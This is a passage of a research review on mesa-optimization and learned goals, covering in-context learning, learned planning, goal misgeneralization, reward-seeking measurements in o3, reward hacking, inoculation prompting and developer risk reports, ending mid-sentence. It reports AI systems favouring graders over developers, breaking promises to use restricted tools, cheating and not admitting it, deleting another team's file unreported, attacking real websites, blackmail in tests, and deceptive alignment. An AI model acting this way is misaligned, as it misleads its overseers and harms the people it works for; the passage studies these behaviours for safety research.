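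*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) examined earlier evidence that examples in the input change a language model's activations in much the same way as training on them does. It found that untrained models, which can't learn from such examples, scored about as high on the same similarity measures. It also pointed out that training can adjust a layer using information from later layers, while each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated when the model processes its input. In the network described earlier, which outputs u × v × x, for example, the right change to u depends on v, which comes later.

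Induction heads are a rival explanation for at least some in-context learning. Transformers often contain these heads, which match the current item to a similar earlier one and copy what followed it. In the worked example, an induction head would match the query 3 most strongly with the input 2 and predict 4. Copying is a poor way to do regression but is useful for text, where a name that appeared once often appears again. The 2023 study of sequences found that copying worked much less well than regression as the items became more complex, but it did not test this on language. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

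Gradient descent is a well-supported account of what some small transformers do on artificial tasks, but it remains a hypothesis for the large models that people use.

### Building the optimizer in

Engineers need not wait for training to discover an optimizer. Some recent language models contain one by design. DeltaNet, for example, takes a gradient step inside the network each time it reads a token. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, went further and built a layer that finds the best fit to everything it has read so far. For a model with one weight, this is

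w = Σ yᵢxᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the estimate from becoming extreme. With λ close to zero, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) give 10/5 = 2, and (1, 2) and (3, 6) give 20/10 = 2. The layer therefore predicts 6 for a query of 3 in both cases, whereas a fixed step of 0.2 gives 12 in the second.

At every size tested, up to 1 billion weights, MesaNet language models predicted text better on average than other recurrent designs and than transformers with the same basic structure. They did better than transformers early in a text, but transformers were better at predicting later tokens and at recalling particular items from the input. MesaNet does more calculation for each token than most other recurrent designs.

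MesaNet suggests that fitting a model to the input helps with predicting language, which makes it more plausible that ordinary transformers would learn to do something similar, but it doesn't show that they have. MesaNet uses conjugate gradient, an iterative way of solving equations, which the researchers chose partly because it runs efficiently on modern hardware. The model resembles an optimizer because they designed it that way.

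### Inherited or useful

A network trained by gradient descent may learn to carry out gradient descent because doing so minimizes its loss, which is a simpler explanation than the method being passed on. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on randomly generated regression problems, a single layer of linear attention reaches the lowest possible loss by taking one gradient step. Any training method that reached that loss would produce such a layer, including one that relied on random mutations.

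The network's design largely explains why it learns gradient descent, because a single layer of linear attention can do little more than multiply and add, and a gradient step makes good use of those operations. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved a similar result for a network that applies the same layer several times. The best such network takes several gradient steps, each adjusted to how the inputs usually vary. Their proof limits the network's weights to a form already close to this method, so we can conclude little from it about networks with more freedom.

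If a network inherited its learning method from its optimizer, changing the optimizer should change the method. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their 2022 networks with Adam but found plain gradient descent or GD++ inside them. Rabinowitz's networks learned in much the same way whether SGD or Adam had trained them. However, both optimizers use gradients. A stronger test would be to train the attention layer with evolution strategies, which do not use gradients. If the layer still took a gradient step, it could not have inherited that step from its optimizer.

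Researchers can also keep the optimizer and change the problem. A method inherited from the optimizer should stay the same, while one learned because it is useful should change with the task or the network. The bandit networks changed their method when the two levers became related. Gatmiry and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers learned to imitate Newton's method, which converges faster than gradient descent. Both results suggest that the networks learned their methods because they were useful.

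Neither test would rule out a weaker kind of inheritance. When several methods solve a problem equally well, inductive bias determines which one the network learns, and it might favour methods that resemble the optimizer. To detect this, researchers would need to train many networks with different optimizers on a task where gradient descent and some other method perform equally well.

### Planning

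Foresight is another property that gradient descent lacks and that might help a network. Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested for it with a task in which the network chooses between two actions. Action A leads to room 1 in 80% of trials and to room 2 in the rest, while action B does the opposite. Each room gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time. Suppose the network chooses A, ends up in room 2 and receives a reward. A learner that repeats whatever action came before a reward will choose A again, while one that takes into account where each action usually leads will choose B, because B is more likely to lead back to room 2.

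The frozen network behaved like the second learner, although an algorithm of the first kind had trained it. The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation by checking how its choices depended on earlier trials. But a network could make the same choices by following a memorized rule, such as switching after a reward that came by the unlikely route, so we need to look inside it to establish that it plans.

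The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play it using only rewards, without built-in search or a model of the game. The trained network solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move.

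Bush, Chung and colleagues later examined a network of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They could read from its activations where it would move and which way it would push each box. When they altered those activations, the network's behaviour changed to follow the altered plan. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search rather than gradient descent. Taufeeque and colleagues found in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024) that such a network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute.

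Another example is the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict its best move two turns ahead from its activations with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activations for the squares involved in those later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

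This shows that the network looks ahead along a good line of play, but not that it compares many lines, as a search program does. Leela's network also learned from games in which the full program had searched for good moves, so its training data already reflected planning. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards, so it is stronger evidence that training without foresight can produce a planner.

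Language models learn from text that people planned, and some models plan too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, chose a rhyme before it wrote the line. Hanna and Ameisen later studied planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one test, a model about to name someone's profession had to choose between "a" and "an". The models that planned already represented a word such as "accountant", which caused them to write "an". The ability increased with size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Similarly, Ma and Rui found that only the 27-billion-weight Gemma model relied on the rhyme it had represented at the line break. Gradient descent trained all these models, so its lack of foresight can't explain why only some of them plan.

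## Whether models adopt the objective they were trained on

A network that can plan may pursue the training objective itself or something that was correlated with it in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes was red, a network trained to reach doors might instead seek out red objects. The network may also have no stable goal and seem to pursue different things in different situations. It can score well in training in all three cases, so researchers have to test it in new situations or examine what it computes to find out which case applies.

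### Coins, keys and a false guide

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated it in deep RL, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it gets past enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

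The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have. When the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agents reached it far more reliably.

An agent that runs to the end could be heading right or heading for the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The training algorithm also used a critic, a component that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to them. Trained on the same rewards, the agent had learned to head right instead of to the coin, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

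The table describes two more of their tasks, one with cheese and one with chests. The task with monsters comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

| Task | What earned reward | What changed after training | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Reaching cheese, which was always in the upper right corner | The cheese was in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
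| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which used up a key | There were twice as many keys as chests, instead of half as many | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Apples and monsters | Eating apples and avoiding monsters, which shields could destroy | Episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 25, long enough to destroy the monsters | Kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples |

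The agent in the last task had some evidence about what earned reward, because during training it was rewarded for each of the few apples it ate and never for a shield. But monsters were nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that put shields first scored well. Afterwards, the agent collected more shields than one trained on 200-step episodes, but fewer than one that pursued only shields. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem.

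Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that nobody had designed. An agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it was often accompanied by a partner bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake, and an agent that pursued reward would have stopped following the bot.

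The effect can occur without RL, or even a change to a model's weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer prompts for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before answering. The computer had prompted for values in every example, so the rule "ask, then answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did.

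These experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers designed many of the tasks to produce a mismatch, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Both groups also define goals by behaviour. An agent that always heads right may be following a simple rule, with no internal representation of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

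### Goals that persist from earlier training

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in its mazes, where agents mostly followed shape. Both groups used PPO, a standard RL algorithm, so the feature an agent follows depends on the objects, images and networks as well as the algorithm.

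Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents trained on one goal throughout, while others switched to a second goal partway through. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs.

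To measure consistency, they gave each object a score and modelled the agent's choice as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing. So in these mazes, agents stayed at least partly consistent when they met something new, and they had preferences that training had not specified.

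Goals from the first stage also affected the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose an object's score is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. All values start at zero, and training raises the values of the goal's colour and shape equally until the goal's score is 4.

1. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and the cross shape a value of 2.
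2. The next goal is a red diamond. It already scores 2 because it is red, so red and diamond each need to rise by only 1.
3. Red is now worth 3, cross 2 and diamond 1.

The agent then chooses a black cross over a black diamond about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded diamonds. If the goals had come in the other order, it would prefer the diamond. Brown and Young observed such effects in their agents, but a version of their model that ignored training order predicted behaviour almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. They used one network design and trained each agent once. Developers also train language models in stages, and we don't know whether early goals persist in those models in the same way.

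Changing the objective may prevent some goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that misses it loses 10 points in that level but only 0.01 points on average, so training may stop before correcting the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximize average reward can fail this way when such levels are rare enough. It proposes minimizing the largest expected regret instead, where regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. The rare level then counts for the full 10 points, and the paper proves that a policy close to the best by this measure avoids the problem. Training still needs a way to find the rare levels. In CoinRun, including them 2% of the time had already helped a great deal.

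### How a model predicts a line break

Language models are first trained on a different objective, next-token prediction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the line-break study that Alexander used in his essay, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. If lines are 60 characters wide and the current line has 55, an eight-character word won't fit, so the next token should be a line break.

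The model receives tokens, not individual characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths to get the character count, which it represents along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that different features are active along different stretches of the curve, much as different place cells in an animal's brain are active when the animal is in different locations. They traced the rotation of the curves to attention heads and checked their account by altering the model's activations.

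This calculation uses lengths and the space left on a line, not the loss that each possible output would produce. As in Turner's argument about reward, the loss shaped the calculation, but the model can carry it out without representing the loss.

The study covers one ability, so it can't show that Claude has no goals elsewhere, but it does show how a model can perform its training task without pursuing its training score. The difference could matter in use, since Langosco and colleagues mention the worry that a prediction system might make self-fulfilling prophecies. Unlike a model that only counts characters, a model that aimed for accurate predictions would have a reason to make the world, or its own text, easier to predict.

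### Models that reason about their graders

RL gives a model more opportunity to learn about its training objective, because high scores often depend on working out what a grader will accept. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) describes this kind of reasoning in OpenAI models. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning that goes outside the task's scenario to consider feedback or oversight. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during part of the RL that improved the capabilities of o3, a reasoning model, and also in newer models. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

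A critical post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions whether the published transcripts support the researchers' claims. One transcript comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, so the model could be expected to consider its circumstances. The discussion also notes that the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same stretch of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not consider metagaming harmful in itself, since a model can reason about a grader and still do what the user asked.

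To find out whether a model pursues the grader's approval, we need cases where the grader and the developers want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believed. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Their method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them.
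2. Fine-tune a second copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

For a behaviour f, the measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap. The second authority is needed because a model that tries to help users might otherwise treat the grader's preferences as the users' own. The researchers also left the grader's preference out of the prompt, because a model might treat it as false or detect a test.

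They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had learned to please. They then tested versions of o3 saved at different points in its RL, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed that tool to finish the job.

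| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, even though they also described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. Across 14 coding tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during RL. Its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

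The gaps are more informative than the individual rates because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, probably by mentioning honesty so much. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one authority. On some tasks, the models seldom recalled the documents' content.

Even so, this is substantial evidence that RL can move a model towards pursuing something close to its training objective. Turner's argument implies that this isn't guaranteed, and the agent that followed the false guide to the spheres shows that it doesn't always happen. One difference is that o3 had read about graders and could work out what they reward, while the sphere agent had only learned a task in a simulated world. We can't tell from this result why the late version cared about the grader. Højmark and colleagues count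 a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal, as a deceptively aligned model would.

The released o3 may differ from these versions. In *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, it scored lower than two versions from before safety training, and a reader suggested that the safety training was responsible. According to the researchers, quoted in the same discussion, reasoning about reward also increased when they gave safety-trained models more capabilities training.

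### Reward hacking and what else it teaches

A model can cheat without pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". This is reward hacking, but the model may do it out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model may also behave well if it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

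Reward hacking and favouring the grader do seem to be related. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On one coding-style choice, the gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the reward hacker. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

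Højmark and colleagues also cite November 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking can increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. If so, a flaw in one task's reward can affect the model's behaviour well beyond that task. How far the effects spread seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating.

The evidence for this comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers reword the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Some answers were programs that passed the supplied test cases but failed on other inputs. The researchers kept the answers and changed the prompts to request such code. When tested with ordinary prompts, the models showed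 less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful abilities. The technique worked in four settings.

Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection afterwards. This may be because a model that already cheats on request has less to learn from another example of doing so. Suppose a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.05 under the ordinary prompt and 0.8 under a prompt that asks for cheating. For a single choice between answers, cross-entropy training pushes the model towards the cheating answer with a strength proportional to 1 minus that answer's probability, which is 0.95 under the ordinary prompt and 0.2 under the prompt that asks for cheating.

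Inoculation did not remove the behaviour altogether. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues studied models trained on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Without such a prompt, the models very rarely misbehaved, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought out the misbehaviour. Some misbehaved when told only that they wrote insecure code, or even that they wrote secure code. The training had tied the behaviour to a wider range of prompts than the researchers had intended.

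These experiments are difficult to explain as inheritance from the optimizer. The answers and the training method were the same, but changing the wording of the data changed the model's behavior. The training objective alone did not determine the result either, since it was cross-entropy in both cases.

### Why cheating rates differ between models

In public comparisons, finished models differ very widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier Google model.

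We can't attribute these differences to the optimizer. The models differ in their data, rewards, graders, size and safety training, and developers disclose little about most of these. Their update rules may also differ, but nobody outside the companies can separate that effect from the rest. The controlled comparison, in which models trained with GRPO hacked a reward and models trained with evolution strategies did not, is better evidence, although the objective changed along with the optimizer. The models were probably all trained with some form of gradient descent, and a shared method can't explain why one cheats in under 1% of runs and another in more than 60%.

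The rates also combine several kinds of behaviour. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, but also crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This behaviour could come from carelessness as easily as from a wish for reward.

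A low cheating rate on one set of tests may not hold on another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The same model can also cheat at very different rates depending on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the share that cheated was 70% among agents that had earlier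 seen a cheat succeed and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record.

A stable goal could produce some of these results. An agent whose goal is always to have its work accepted would cheat more after learning that cheats are accepted. But Vaid found that most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which imitation explains better. In either case, we can't infer a model's goal directly from its cheating rate, because the rate describes its behaviour under certain conditions.

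### What behaviour and internal evidence can each establish

It is much easier to rule out a goal from a model's behaviour than to identify the goal it has. An agent that runs past a visible coin is not pursuing coins in that situation, whatever its network contains. But whichever goal we attribute to an agent, other goals would always have led to the same actions in every test so far. Deceptive alignment, which Shah and colleagues also describe, is the extreme case, because a deceptive model behaves throughout training just as the intended model would.

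Tests are also less reliable when the model can recognize them. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. Both models appeared to put users first. Changing a model's beliefs through training makes such misleading results less likely, as long as the model accepts the new beliefs and doesn't notice where they came from.

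Written reasoning is useful evidence only when the model writes down what affects its choice. On the researchers' tests of reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. A model's activations can provide some of the missing evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

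A model can be aware of a grader without aiming to satisfy it. It might represent the grader's preferences because they help it predict something, just as it represents the width of a line. To show that a representation affects the model's choices, researchers have to change it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. When researchers steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the representation had a causal role in the model's behaviour.

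Finding that a model represents what its grader wants does not establish the model's ultimate goal, because a model that valued approval for its own sake and one that sought approval to avoid being modified could both depend on the same representation. Finding no such representation would also be only weak evidence that the goal is absent, since current tools may miss it, just as they may have missed some of Claude's planned rhymes. Researchers would learn more by changing the model's internal representation of what the grader wants, in situations where its developers want something else, and checking whether the model's choices change to match.

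## What researchers accept and dispute about mesa-optimizers

Researchers disagree about both the evidence for mesa-optimizers and the meaning of the term, so two of them can agree about everything a network did in an experiment and still disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimizer. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two concerns: that a model might optimize when nobody intended it to, and that it might optimize for the wrong thing. Researchers now also disagree about whether current models have objectives of their own and whether those objectives would be dangerous.

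Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers on each of these claims, so the share who accept each one is unknown. Their published arguments give only a rough idea of which claims are more widely accepted.

| Claim | Where researchers stand |
|---|---|
| A trained network can contain a learning or search algorithm | Hardly anyone in the debate denies it |
| Its objective can differ from the training objective | Hardly anyone denies that it can, but they disagree about how often it does |
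| Current language models have coherent objectives of this kind | They disagree, partly about what "coherent" means |
| Such objectives are likely to be hidden or dangerous | They disagree most here, with confident people on both sides |

The first two claims are easy to accept because they are only about what can happen. In a wiki entry on the subject, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom make the stronger claim that a mesa-optimizer will typically not have exactly the same aim as its base optimizer. That is a claim about frequency, but their example, human evolution, is a single case.

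### What counts as an optimizer

Under the 2019 definition, a model is an optimizer only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, without comparing options. It still reliably brings the room to the set temperature. In 2020 the researcher Abram Demski distinguished mesa-optimizers that search from ones that control, as a thermostat does. Both kinds count as optimizers if we define an optimizer as something that steers outcomes.

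The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level is therefore an optimizer in the broad sense, but nobody has shown that it is one in the narrow sense.

The narrow definition is harder to apply, but it draws a useful distinction. If somebody bricks up the usual route to a red door, a network that compares routes can find another one, while a network that has only learned to move towards red may keep pushing against the bricks. Someone replying to Demski doubted that the distinction is so sharp. A network built only from control mechanisms might approximate a search quite well, just as simple linear estimates can come close to an answer that calculus gives exactly.

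Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimization" in a milder sense, to describe a transformer fitting a small model to the examples in its input. This process improves a prediction and serves no further goal. There is good evidence for this kind of mesa-optimizer, but it has little bearing on whether a language model has plans of its own.

Byrnes proposed another category in 2020, the "steered optimizer". This is a learning and planning system that people build on purpose, unlike the inner optimizer in the original account, which training produces without anyone designing it. A second system steers it with rewards while it learns, as Byrnes thinks evolutionarily older parts of the brain steer the neocortex. The steered optimizer can still end up with a different goal from the one the rewards were meant to teach, so building it deliberately doesn't remove the alignment problem.

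### Whether "the likelihood of mesa-optimization" means anything

Rohin Shah wrote in 2020 that he did not understand what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimization, because its two obvious readings give very different answers. One is the chance that a capable model will go on learning with its weights frozen, which is close to 100%. The other is the chance that the weights encode a search algorithm, and good behaviour on a task is almost no evidence about that. Shah had first read "search" in the 2019 paper as an example meant to represent learning in general, and found that other readers each understood it differently.

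One reply clarified the question as asking how likely it is that future networks will contain a search. It compared this to asking in 2015 how likely it was that RL systems in 2020 would have one policy that chose among several smaller ones, which was a sensible question at the time. Shah agreed that the question could be read this way, but objected that people who said they had become more worried about mesa-optimization were citing results that gave no information about what happens inside the network when it runs.

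Hubinger argued more directly that some learning must happen inside the model, because RL can use the reward for an action only after the model has taken it. If choosing a good action requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself. A critic answered that training can update the weights after every step, so it could make any lasting change that the model could make, and whatever happens within one step hardly counts as learning.

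Hubinger's counterexample was text prediction, in which a model has to infer the writer's aim from the prompt. The critic accepted that this is learning in the everyday sense, but did not accept that it requires a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model. By the end, the two agreed about what the model has to achieve and were unsure only about how it does so. Hubinger also said that language modelling meets all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers.

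### Terms that do not require search

Researchers can use most later terms without knowing what algorithm a model runs. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) still defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned model that optimizes, but it describes the problem as closing the gap between the training objective and the model's own objective in situations unlike those in training. Goal misgeneralization also involves this gap, but it doesn't require the model to be an optimizer. Researchers can show it by watching a competent agent go to the wrong place, as Shah and colleagues did in 2022.

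*AI Deception* (2025) explains deceptive alignment using the newer term, goal misgeneralization. A model whose goal misgeneralizes has a motive that its developers did not intend. If the model is also intelligent enough and knows enough about its own situation, it may pretend to be aligned to protect that motive. Joe Carlsmith's term "scheming" likewise describes a model by its goals, knowledge and strategy. A scheming model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, whether it arrives at the plan by an internal search, by reasoning in text or in some other way.

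The distinction between inner and outer alignment has also become less clear. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites Shah's point that researchers may classify the same failure differently. For example, an agent trained in the mazes where every door is red might learn to head for red things. This is an inner failure because the agent has learned the wrong objective. But we could equally call it an outer failure, because the reward, as the developers applied it in those mazes, didn't favor doors over red things.

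Anthropic went furthest in its August 2026 risk report, which defines misalignment without mentioning objectives. The definition, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. This includes a scheme that never shows in the content of the output.

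The definition covers far more than mesa-optimizers, but it leaves out honest mistakes. Mowshowitz reports Nate Soares's objection that a model could be careless when launching other agents or training a new model, and so produce a misaligned system without performing any misaligned computation itself.

### Anthropic's case that its models lack dangerous goals

Developers' risk reports are the most detailed statements about whether current models have coherent objectives of their own, although the developers have an interest in the answer. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Claude Opus 4.6 with high but not perfect confidence. It gave several reasons:

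- Claude Opus 4.5 was similar in training and ability, and months of use had produced no significant warning signs.
- The RL tasks seemed too narrow to reward seeking power. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 100 for this risk, and apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none got more than 18.
- Researchers who tried to create misaligned models found it hard to make one that was coherent or subtle. In one project they needed heavy-handed training to instil a hidden objective, and then more training to stop the model from readily confessing it.
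- The model still made mistakes with dates and deleted files by accident, so it seemed too unreliable to hide a goal across a great many monitored conversations.

The third reason is the most relevant to inductive bias, because it suggests that small changes to ordinary training don't easily produce a model with a hidden plan. But the experiments mostly used models weaker than Opus 4.6. The scoring of RL tasks is weaker evidence, because one Claude model judged the training of another and might have missed the same things.

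Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without permission, and thought that "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" explained most of these cases. So its conclusion is compatible with the model having an objective fairly close to what RL rewards. It ruled out only a more specific and dangerous goal that the model would work to conceal.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, but put less weight on experience with earlier models because this model was much more capable. It also lists five ways training could produce misalignment.

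| Source | How it arises | Would the later training data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training rewards the bad behaviour itself, such as writing a program that only passes the tests | Yes |
| Emergent | Training rewards one kind of bad behaviour, and the model generalizes to other kinds | Yes |
| Pretraining | The model learns the behaviour in pretraining, and later training does not remove it | No |
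| Proxy | Each example looks harmless, but together they teach the wrong lesson | No |
| Deceptive | The model hides misaligned reasoning and produces harmless-looking data | No |

Only deceptive misalignment requires a model to deliberately conceal what it is doing. Anthropic believes pretraining is the root cause of the blackmail Claude models have committed in tests. This fits the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that people blackmail too, since pretraining text comes mostly from people. Under proxy misalignment, Anthropic mentions that rewards for long-range planning could in theory teach a model to seek power even if every rewarded outcome was harmless, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

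In some cybersecurity tests, Claude models had unintended access to the real internet. Mowshowitz reports that this happened in 141,006 runs and led to three break-ins at real websites, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Anthropic later analysed a transcript in which the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence more obvious, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

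Anthropic called these actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise. It had earlier told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company. Both descriptions may be partly right. The misconfiguration gave the models access to real targets, and a strong tendency to finish the task led them to attack. A model can therefore do harm while pursuing an objective that isn't hidden and is close to what its training rewarded.

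### METR's review

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and still unknown. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular circumstances. Mowshowitz objects that misalignment could appear only when the model is confident nobody is testing it. A deceptively aligned model's misalignment would then count as context-dependent, and the distinction would offer little comfort.

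Four lines of evidence support the conclusion: experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned ones, the training process and the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates the conclusion from each as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the combined confidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and each of four checks would miss such a goal 30% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all four miss it in 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, of cases. After a model passes them all, the chance that it has a hidden goal is

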